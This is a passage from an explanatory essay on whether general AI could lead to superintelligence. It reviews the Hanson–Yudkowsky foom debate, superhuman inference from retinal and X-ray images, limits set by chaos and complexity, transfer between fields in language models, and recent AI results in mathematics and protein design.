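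These results make it hard to argue that machines cannot learn unfamiliar puzzles as efficiently as people do. They do not directly test Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion, because solving a puzzle does not make the solver better at designing AI. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch a fourth version of its benchmark in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. That version would test the abstraction barrier more directly.

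### A few insights or many pieces

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". MIRI published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Hanson expected ability to come mostly from accumulated knowledge and many specialised components, which different companies would develop and trade. Progress would then come in many small steps, and no company would get far ahead. Yudkowsky expected a few insights into mind design to matter most, and thought a system that used them to improve itself could gain a decisive lead. They also disagreed about why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky attributed this to a better brain design, while Hanson thought humans had made a one-time gain when they became able to accumulate culture.

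In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. The program had one neural network where AlphaGo had two, used no features designed by experts, and played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go. In two years, Go programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to playing far better than any of them, without any program needing to redesign itself.

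Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like the methods computers use to sort lists. People solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and he expected a broadly capable AI to need a great many of them. He thought the best evidence would be how complex such systems turned out to be.

Language models now provide some of that evidence. Their basic design is fairly simple, and a single network can do a wide variety of tasks. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo observed that OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 had used a standard design and a lot of computing power to beat many specialised algorithms. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth on this point. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson had said that examples of single innovations with large effects would change his mind. The transformer,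 the network design behind most language models, is arguably such an innovation.

But language models get much of their ability from accumulated human knowledge, which is what Hanson thought mattered. And no company has gained a large, lasting lead over the others. In the December results that Faisal reports, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software, scoring 81.2% against 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. With software that preserved the models' reasoning, OpenAI's model scored 100% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5%. DeepMind's lead in Go was also short. Facebook released a program based on the same method in May 2018.

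Some of the best ARC entries also look like Hanson's combinations of pieces. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. It combined an open-source Chinese language model, OpenAI's Codex agent software, a separate program for running the model efficiently, and many improvements of its own. Frieder concluded that no single component explained the result. But the entry was built around one general model, and the other pieces mostly helped that model perform better.

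The evidence so far therefore favours Yudkowsky on how simple a general system can be, and Hanson on how widely the ability to build one would spread. It does not settle what happens when AI systems do most of the research themselves, the situation Yudkowsky cared about most.

### Superhuman services without a general agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed another way that AI's abilities could be divided. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he accepted that AI could surpass people at practically every task, but thought a large collection of AI services could do this without one general agent that had goals of its own. Each service would do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stop.

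One of these jobs would be developing new services. If AI automated more and more of that work, the collection of services could improve faster and faster without any one system rewriting itself. AlphaZero fits this picture quite well, since one training method produced three separate specialists.

One objection is that many jobs do not divide neatly into services. Someone who hires a builder wants them to deal with whatever problems turn up behind the walls, and nobody can list those in advance. A general agent can change its plan halfway through, so customers may prefer one even if a specialist would do each part slightly better. Another objection is that separate specialists cannot benefit from what the others have learned unless someone finds a way to pass it on.

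Developers have mostly chosen general models. One language model now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions, tasks that used to need separate systems. Drexler's idea better describes how people use these models. In Frieder's entry, several agents work on a puzzle separately and another revises their answers. Each agent has a limited job, but they all run on the same general model.

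Drexler does not really argue that AI would stop at the human level. A collection of services that did everything better than people, including AI research, might well meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, which allows for collectives, though it would not be the single intellect that Bostrom described in 1998.

It does challenge the claim that a machine gains much from knowing many fields. If narrow specialists could do every job equally well, cross-domain transfer would add little. The success of general models is some evidence that transfer adds more, but they may also have succeeded because building one large model is cheaper than building thousands of small ones.

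## 2018 to 2026: What machines perceive and infer that people cannot

AlphaGo Zero had complete information about the board and the rules, but evidence about the world is rarely that complete. The third step of the argument is that machines could still learn more from incomplete evidence than people do, because they can take in kinds of data that human senses can't and draw more conclusions from the same data. *That Alien Message* supported this claim with a story. Researchers have since tested parts of the claim, and some of the clearest results come from medical images.

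### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

Eye doctors routinely photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In 2017, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google trained neural networks on such photographs from 284,335 patients (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*). The networks learned to estimate a patient's sex, age and blood pressure, among other things, without being told which features to use.

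The usual measure of success at a yes-or-no task like this is the AUC, which here is the chance that the network rates a randomly chosen photograph of a man's eye as more likely to be male than one of a woman's. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. On two groups of new patients, the AUC for sex was 0.97. In the larger group, the network's estimates of age were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age every time.

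In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of retinal photographs and asked them to pick the man's eye in each pair. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, no better than chance or than people who had never studied a retina. The comparable figure for Google's networks is about 97%, because AUC measures how often a network would choose correctly from such a pair.

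Networks predict sex from retinal photographs less accurately when the photographs come from another hospital or a mixed population of patients. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reached an AUC of 0.93, but their network's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on another hospital's images. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) reached an AUC of 0.80 in a mixed population of clinic patients.

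Delavari and colleagues also wanted to know which features a network was using, so they trained their own and made images of the features that most affected its answers. The images suggested 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes, which they measured on new photographs. Nine held up, and five of those held up again on a further set. For example, men's retinas have longer and more branched blood vessels and a darker area around the optic disc.

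They then taught the ophthalmologists these differences in about fifteen minutes. The doctors picked correctly 74% of the time in practice, and in a test afterwards they did far better than they had before the training.

So the doctors had been able to see at least part of the difference. They hadn't known what to look for, and had little reason to find out, since they normally know a patient's sex. The result is therefore better evidence for superhuman inference than for superhuman perception. The networks found a pattern that specialists had missed in the kind of image they look at every day.

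### Recorded race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images, but could not explain what signal the networks used. They treat race as a social category, not a biological one. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), reports that networks trained on chest X-rays from one source identified Black patients in X-rays from another with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, so the networks are unlikely to have relied on one hospital's practices.

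The researchers tested the obvious explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65. Hiding the brightest parts of the image, which removes information about bone density, made almost no difference.

The researchers also degraded the images. One filter removed the large shapes and left only fine texture, until the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays, but the networks still did well. The networks did better than chance even when the researchers shrank each X-ray to sixteen pixels.

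The evidence that people cannot do this task is weaker than for the retina, because it rests on a widespread belief among radiologists that the task is almost impossible rather than on a test like the one the ophthalmologists took. Another group's network got an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the group's training method lowered the score, but they did not have the images to check.

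A network can also pick up such a signal without being trained to. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to detect disease, kept its weights fixed and trained one new layer on top to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86, so the original network had already learned features that carry information about race. A machine may therefore base a medical decision on something its users don't know about and can't check by looking.

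### Data that people cannot read directly

Some data suit human senses much less than pictures do. One type of eye scan measures reflected light at many depths and builds a three-dimensional volume, which a doctor usually examines slice by slice. Munk and colleagues found that a model's AUC for predicting sex rose from 0.80 with a flat photograph to 0.84 with one slice and 0.90 with the whole volume. The average error in predicting age fell from 6.3 years to 4.5.

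A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, often hundreds long, and nobody can see the shape by reading them. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the letters, and Genewein and colleagues count it as superhuman in that one field. Similarly, a weather forecaster looks at maps, but a network can work directly on the underlying grids of temperature, pressure and wind at many heights, using all of the numbers together.

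Engineers can also give a machine a new sense. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A self-driving car can use lidar all the time, but the readings would distract a human driver.

### Specialised and general models

Every network described so far is specialised, trained on many labelled examples of one kind of data. The argument from AGI to superintelligence is about general systems, which have a much poorer record.

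Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LMOD+*, tested general models that handle both text and images on a large collection of eye images. When asked for the patient's sex, nearly all the models scored within about one percentage point of 50%, and their answers about age were not much better than guesses. The images did contain the information needed for other tasks, since small specialised networks that the team trained on the same collection named parts of the eye correctly 94% of the time and judged the stage of one retinal disease correctly 98% of the time. But the general models were fairly small and openly available, and they had no training on the task, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

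Those models still have gaps in ordinary vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 problems that require looking at one part of an image after another, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. In July, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them, the best result among six leading models, while three people averaged 96.1%.

In November, *MarrBench* (2026) tested newer models on classic tasks such as outlining objects and finding defects. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 65 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each scored 60. All three outlined all 11 glands in a tissue image. Only Gemini marked both defects in a circuit board photograph, and the other two missed a thin trace. *MarrBench* differs too much from the earlier test to show how fast the models are improving.

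A general model can, however, make up for what it can't perceive by running a specialised network and reading the result, or by writing the code to train one. Korot and colleagues built theirs with software that automates most of that work. Any machine that can use such tools has access to superhuman perception, but so do people, so the machine's advantage is smaller than the comparison with the unaided eye suggests. The machine can still run thousands of specialised networks quickly and combine their results.

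### How much data people and models need

The retinal studies also allow a rough comparison of how much data people and networks need to learn the same thing. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), by the team that tested the ophthalmologists, compares the results of several studies with the number of photographs used in training.

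| Study | Training photographs | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Delavari and colleagues, 2023 | 3,306 | 0.73 |
| Delavari and colleagues, 2025 (patients with diabetic eye disease) | 2,071 | 0.75 |

The ophthalmologists practised on 100 photographs (50 pairs) and were right about 74% of the time. A network needed more than thirty times as many photographs to do equally well. The comparison favours the doctors, because they had decades of experience of seeing and had just been told what to look for, which a network had discovered. The networks in the last two rows also had some earlier training, on everyday photographs or healthy eyes.

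Language models need far more text to learn a language than children need speech. Genewein and colleagues mention text collections of three trillion tokens, which would take a person roughly 200,000 years to get through at 30,000 words a day, yet children learn to speak within a few years. This inefficiency may soon matter more, because developers could run out of high-quality human text later this decade. They may be able to replace it with data from simulations or text generated by models.

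The learning described so far happens slowly, during training. A model can also learn within a prompt, by working out a pattern from the examples or feedback it has just received, without changing its weights. This can be very fast, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games showed.

But a model learns much more from a few examples in a prompt when its earlier training has supplied most of the relevant concepts. Qin and colleagues gave one small model three worked examples before asking it to name parts of the eye. Its score roughly doubled, from 0.11 to 0.24 out of 1, but was still poor.

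It is therefore hard to say whether people or models learn more efficiently in general. Genewein and colleagues make a related point about AIXI, the theoretical agent that uses evidence as well as possible. AIXI is a method of learning, so it should be compared with a model's design and training method before the model has seen any data. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. A fair comparison with people is also hard to choose, because evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, and an adult also has years of experience and schooling.

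The most relevant comparison for the argument about superintelligence is how quickly an adult and a trained model learn something new. The best models have caught up with adults on unfamiliar puzzles. Training these models is slow and expensive, but the developer has to do it only once.

### Chaos and missing evidence

Even perfect inference cannot predict a chaotic system such as the weather far ahead, because tiny errors in measuring its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures the temperature to within 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 3.2 degrees. That takes five doublings, so the forecast is useful for five days.

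Now suppose the instruments become a thousand times more precise. The error starts at 0.0001 degrees and takes about fifteen days to reach 3.2. In general, if *e* is the starting error and *E* is the largest acceptable one, the forecast lasts for

log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

Making *e* a thousand times smaller extends the forecast by log₂(1,000), or about ten days. A superintelligence might build better instruments and a better model of the atmosphere, but each further thousandfold reduction in *e* would still add only about ten days.

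An AI might not always need to predict an unstable process if it can control it. Branwen cites a remark, usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. A cyclist can't predict how the bicycle will wobble a minute from now, but can keep it upright with small corrections. This works only where somebody can measure and act often enough. Genewein and colleagues point out that imprecise measurements limit control as well as prediction.

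Sometimes the evidence doesn't contain the answer, as with the falling apple. The networks that predicted sex so well from images of the retina were almost useless for blood sugar, where their estimates explained only 9% of the variation between patients. More training data might improve those estimates, but if a photograph contains no information about a patient's blood sugar, finding it out requires a blood test.

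### Hard problems and impossible ones

Some critics think the difficulty of problems will keep machines from getting far ahead of people. A standard example is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list. For every known method, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of cities. If each extra city doubled the time, a computer a million times faster could handle only about twenty more cities in the same time.

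The writer Ramez Naam argued that runaway growth in intelligence would stop if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. In that case, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new one only 70% as intelligent as itself.

Branwen replies that the AI could always copy itself, producing a successor 100% as intelligent. Naam's argument also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, but a capable machine could help obtain more.

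Branwen mainly replies that worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to how hard practical problems are, because it concerns the hardest possible cases and usually exact answers. Programs have found the shortest route through lists of up to 85,900 cities. For a list of 1.9 million cities, they have found a route at most 0.05% longer than the best possible. Go is extremely hard in the same formal sense, yet programs beat every human player. A machine doesn't have to solve such problems perfectly to outperform people, because people don't solve them perfectly either.

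Small advantages can also add up. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak with a leading chess program from 2016 that was rated 476 points higher. The program's expected score is about 94% in a single game, but it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a slight edge in each business or investment decision builds up over thousands of decisions.

This convincingly answers the claim that complexity theory sets a practical limit on what machines can do. It does not show how large their advantage will be, and Branwen accepts that this would take a much more detailed analysis. It also doesn't answer Naam's broader worry about diminishing returns, because that worry doesn't depend on worst cases.

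Other problems are impossible for any machine. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong. Kurt Gödel had already shown that any consistent set of rules strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some statements that the rules can neither prove nor disprove. These results show that a superintelligence would not know everything, but they apply to people too, and many particular programs and statements can still be settled.

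### Whether trained people are already near the ceiling

Another objection is that some important fields leave little room for improvement. Genewein and colleagues mention the possibility that AI will be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who coined the phrase, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that few real tasks are like chess, where human limitations leave machines much room to do better. In many other tasks, they think, most of the remaining error comes from chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

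Forecasting accuracy has a limit. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average, while someone who says 60% scores 0.22. That difference could take hundreds of questions to detect, but it would be worth a lot of money to anyone who bets repeatedly.

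However, more evidence can raise the ceiling on forecasting accuracy, because the chance of an event depends on what the forecaster knows. Two candidates may seem equally likely to win an election to someone who has read only the national polls, while someone who has also read every local newspaper may see a clear favorite. A machine with more evidence could therefore forecast better than people who make the best possible use of less. Chaos limits how much extra evidence can help in some fields, but nobody has shown that the best human forecasters have already reached that limit in politics.

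Agreement among experts is not enough to show that people are near the limit of what is possible either. Before 2017, an ophthalmologist could reasonably have thought that a retinal photograph held no useful information about sex, because no colleague could do better than chance. Neural networks then learned to tell a man's retina from a woman's in 97% of pairs. Chess champions also could not tell how far they were from perfect play until programs began to find their mistakes. The most direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is to give machines and the best human teams the same questions before anyone knows the answers. A lasting lead for the machines would refute the prediction, while a tie could mean either that both had reached the limit or that both were still well below it.

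Persuasion is harder to test, because researchers can't ethically try to talk people into seriously harming themselves. The limit on persuasion also depends on the listener, because some people will refuse whatever anyone says. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about a single conversation, a machine only as persuasive as a trained person could hold millions of conversations at once.

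## 2020 to 2026: Whether knowledge carries over from one field to another

The second step of the argument claims that a machine with knowledge of many fields would gain a lot from having it all in one place, because what it knows about one field would help it in others. A machine could surpass people in many fields, one at a time, without gaining anything this way. Solomonoff had no capable machine on which to test the idea when he wrote about two experts in the same head, but researchers now have many.

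"Transfer" can mean three different things. The first is competence in more than one field, like that of a doctor who plays the violin, even though the two skills may have nothing to do with each other. The second is training in one subject that improves another, as when her Latin helps her learn Italian. The third is combining ideas from two fields to make something new, as when she designs a better stethoscope because she understands how the body of a violin carries sound. Language models are clearly competent in many fields, but that alone doesn't show that their knowledge of one field improves their work in another.

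### One factor behind many scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. A single number for each person, the general factor or *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. Researchers have since applied the same statistics to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) as a mental test.

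The general factor is usually stronger in models than in people. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found that it explained 66% of the variation across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026) reports the highest figure, 90%, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

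Other studies found that a single factor explains less of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70%, but keeps two more in its model. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the figure at about half. An early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors instead of one, which it interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. They explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation, respectively.

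These percentages depend partly on how many tests a study uses. If every pair among *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, then by Krakauer's method the general factor explains a share of

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*.

Five unrelated tests would therefore still give 20%. Krakauer's 90% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88, where 1 means that the test scores rise and fall together perfectly.

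Krakauer also found that the factor explained less of the variation among newer models. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length. Four models are too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer acknowledges, but the leading models do have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics, but 164 on its index for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

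### Why the general factor doesn't prove transfer

A company could sell chess, Go and shogi programs as a package. Each program would have its own neural network, as AlphaZero's versions did, and the company would retrain all three every year with more computing power. The yearly scores in the three games would rise together, so a single factor would explain nearly all the variation, even though training in chess never improved the package's play in Go.

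Something similar could explain much of the factor in language models. Early models were bad at nearly everything, and later ones improved across the board because developers used more data and computing power. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Krakauer adds that the models learn from much of the same internet text, and that developers work to improve scores on well-known benchmarks.

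Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A single general ability would be expected to produce such a small difference, but so would separate abilities that all improve each year, so the comparison doesn't settle whether knowledge carries over from one field to another.

Psychologists have had the same argument about people. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor could arise without a general ability if each test drew on many small skills and the tests shared some of them. That would allow some transfer, since practising a small skill would help wherever it was needed. Correlations can't show whether transfer happens in language models. Finding out requires training a model in one field and testing it in another.

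### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used two methods to further train Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights, only on mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. In imitation training, it learned to reproduce solutions written by a larger model.

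Training raised the model's average score on four mathematics tests from 27.7% to 53.8% with reinforcement learning and to 49.8% with imitation. Reinforcement learning also improved the model's performance at programming and on graduate-level science questions, and raised its average on tests of conversation, common sense and following instructions from 45.7% to 53.2%. Imitation training lowered that average from 45.7% to 21.1% and made the model worse at programming.

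Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, this ratio was about 80% for other kinds of reasoning. But most of this comes from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the ratio is about 15%.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of the experiment with the same base model and mathematics problems from the same collection. The table shows percentage scores before and after reinforcement learning.

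| Test | Huan and colleagues: before | After | Cheng and colleagues: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 29.4 | 35.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 42.4 | 47.3 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 54.3 | 66.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 59.6 |
| Spotting made-up information (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 29.1 |

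The two teams measured the same untrained model at 10.7% and 54.3% on the same planning test. A gap that large probably comes from differences in how they asked the questions or scored the answers. If so, much of the apparent gain in planning may have come from learning to answer in the expected format. Both experiments found gains in programming and science, though these were smaller in the second. The last two gains in the first experiment were losses in the second.

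The same mathematics training could also make one model better at using software tools and another worse. When Cheng and colleagues gave it to Google's Gemma-3-12B, the model's tool-use score rose from 43.3% to 52.6%, while Qwen's fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. Gemma's planning score fell from 69.3% to 65.0%.

Mathematics and programming seem to help each other more reliably, at least in Qwen. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems, the model scored 46.2% on a 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 33.1% when trained on mathematics alone. Both versions trained for the same number of steps, so the one with programming problems practised slightly less mathematics. The contest has only 30 problems, but that version also did better on the other three mathematics tests.

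Some subjects benefit much more than others from training on other subjects. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes training a smaller Qwen model separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Each kind of training improved the model's mathematics, though puzzles helped least. Its logic and puzzle scores hardly changed unless it trained on logic or puzzles.

A model's improvement in a subject it hasn't practised can also come from a teacher model that knows the subject. In one kind of training, a small model writes answers and a stronger model corrects them token by token. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that corrections on programming or science questions generally improved the small model's mathematics, but the choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of subject. The small model may have learned its teacher's way of reasoning, in which case programming itself taught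 it little mathematics.

### Methods that carry over

Cheng and colleagues compared the methods Qwen used before and after the mathematics training. In one programming question, the model had to find places where one piece of text occurs close to another. The original model compared the occurrences pair by pair in all 16 attempts. After training on mathematics alone, the model used binary search in 11 of 16 attempts. Binary search repeatedly rules out half of what remains, much as a person looks up a word in a paper dictionary by opening it near the middle.

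Cheng and colleagues explain transfer as a change in which methods a model prefers. In their simplified model, with a single training problem, the new probability of using a method on another task is proportional to

old probability × (change in its probability on the training problem)^*c*,

where *c* measures how similar the two tasks look to the model.

Suppose the model uses method A on the training problem 20% of the time and method B 80%. Only A works, so training raises A's share to 80%, multiplying it by 4, and cuts B's to 20%, multiplying it by ¼. Suppose also that the model chose A and B equally often on another task before training, and that *c* is ½ for that task. Training then multiplies A's share by 2 and B's by ½, which makes A four times as likely as B, so the model now uses A 80% of the time. The success rate on this task rises from 50% to 80% if the task also needs A, but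 falls to 20% if it needs B.

This would explain why training in one subject can help with a second and harm a third. It also suggests that similar methods matter more than similar subject matter. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The topics included probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements), and the reasoning methods included double counting, which means counting the same thing in two ways and setting the results equal.

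Researchers tested whether a model that has to solve a probability problem by double counting, for example, learns more from combinatorics problems that use the same method or from probability problems that use another. They designed the comparisons so that no set of problems could do better merely because it was better training material in general. Across five models and two sets of topics and methods, training on the same method helped more than training on the same topic in all 40 comparisons. All the topics were within mathematics, so the result doesn't show how far methods transfer beyond it.

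Preferring fewer methods can leave a model solving fewer problems when it gets many attempts. On the 2024 contest, Qwen's chance of solving a problem at the first attempt roughly doubled after the mathematics training, from 15.7% to 33.5%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 90% of the problems and the trained model solved 83%. On a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, the trained model did better both at the first attempt and after 1,024 attempts.

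All these experiments used small models and briefly trained them further in one or two subjects. Developers train leading models on every field at once, so if performance in one field drops, they can add more material from that field. The experiments also can't measure any transfer that had already happened in pre-training. But they do show that a model's knowledge of one field doesn't automatically improve its work in another.

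### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Combining ideas from two fields can produce a discovery even when learning one field doesn't make anyone better at the other. The classic case is from 1986 and involved no AI. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, had been reading two sets of medical papers. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump, and helps blood vessels relax. The other reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have viscous blood, platelets that clump easily and blood vessels that constrict too much.

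Together, the papers suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. The two groups of researchers did not cite each other, and Swanson found no paper that had made the connection. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), he argued that the published literature must contain many other unnoticed discoveries like this. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's without an underlying disease, but not in those with one.

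The number of possible connections between fields grows much faster than the number of fields. 1,000 fields form 499,500 pairs. Someone who has mastered three fields can look for connections in three of those pairs, while a model that knows all 1,000 could in principle look in every pair. This is the best reason to expect a machine with no more than expert ability in each field to make discoveries that experts miss.

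But most pairs contain nothing useful, and many connections that look promising are false. Swanson's idea needed a trial with patients, which takes just as long when the idea comes from a machine. The advantage should therefore appear first in fields where checking an idea is quick.

### The unit distance problem

For some years, language models had vast knowledge but didn't connect ideas from different fields to make discoveries. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls asking the head of Anthropic, about two years earlier, why this was. Models now make such connections in mathematics. One of the first famous results, in May 2026, disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946.

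The problem is to place *n* dots on a flat sheet so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A row of dots spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because nearly every dot has four neighbours and each pair involves two dots.

The same grid gives more pairs if five steps count as one unit. Each dot then has four partners straight along the rows and columns, and eight more that are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes twelve partners per dot, or about 6*n* pairs. Finding even better distances requires knowing which whole numbers are the sum of two squares in many ways, which is a question in number theory. So Erdős's approach to this geometry problem already used a second field.

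Erdős conjectured that nothing could do much better than such grids. In his best grids, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n* but more slowly than *n*^1.01 or any other fixed power above 1. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows faster than some fixed power above 1. It built them using algebraic number theory, which studies number systems made by adding the solutions of equations to the ordinary fractions. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…*.

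More results followed quickly. Genewein and colleagues' examples include a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a smooth flow can break down after a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Patel writes that the proof took 88 hours and solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

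Breadth of knowledge probably contributed to this record, but so did persistence. In Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, the mathematician Ken Ono says he doubts he can ask a question that AI can't match with an area of mathematics. Patel credits the results to this ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, combined with persistence. Nobody has measured how much each contributes. The obvious way to do so would be to compare the system with one that is equally persistent but trained on fewer fields.

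### Proteins designed by a general model

Biology is a harder test because a new molecule has to work in a laboratory. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually use specialised models to design proteins. The new proteins were meant to bind to a chosen target molecule, as an antibody binds to part of a virus. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets.

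About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). That rate can be high enough to be useful, because a laboratory that tests 20 designs has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds, if each has an independent 11% chance.

Specialised models helped GPT-6.2 supply the protein sequences and choose which candidates to test. The experiment therefore shows that a general model can combine knowledge of biology with programming and the use of expert tools. It doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 added. Measuring that would require running the specialised models on the same targets without it. Success rates vary a lot between targets, so the 11% success rate means little without that comparison.

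### Answering questions and asking them

In the unit distance case, the model answered a question a person had asked eighty years earlier. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (2026), Ord argues that choosing such questions is a separate ability from answering them, and that there is very little evidence that AI systems have it.

A machine that lacked this ability could not make up for it by trying every question in turn. If a mathematical statement is one line of 80 characters, each chosen from 50 symbols, there are about 10¹³⁶ possible lines. A machine that settled a million of them every second would need about 10¹³⁰ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Mathematicians somehow find the interesting questions while looking at only a tiny fraction of the dull ones.

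Ord also tries to measure how much of a discovery lies in the question. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the question of whether it is true contains 199 of them, and the answer adds one. A good question therefore already contains a lot of information, but counting bits is a poor measure of effort. It is easy to ask whether some extremely distant digit of pi is odd, and the answer is a single bit, but nobody may ever be able to work it out.

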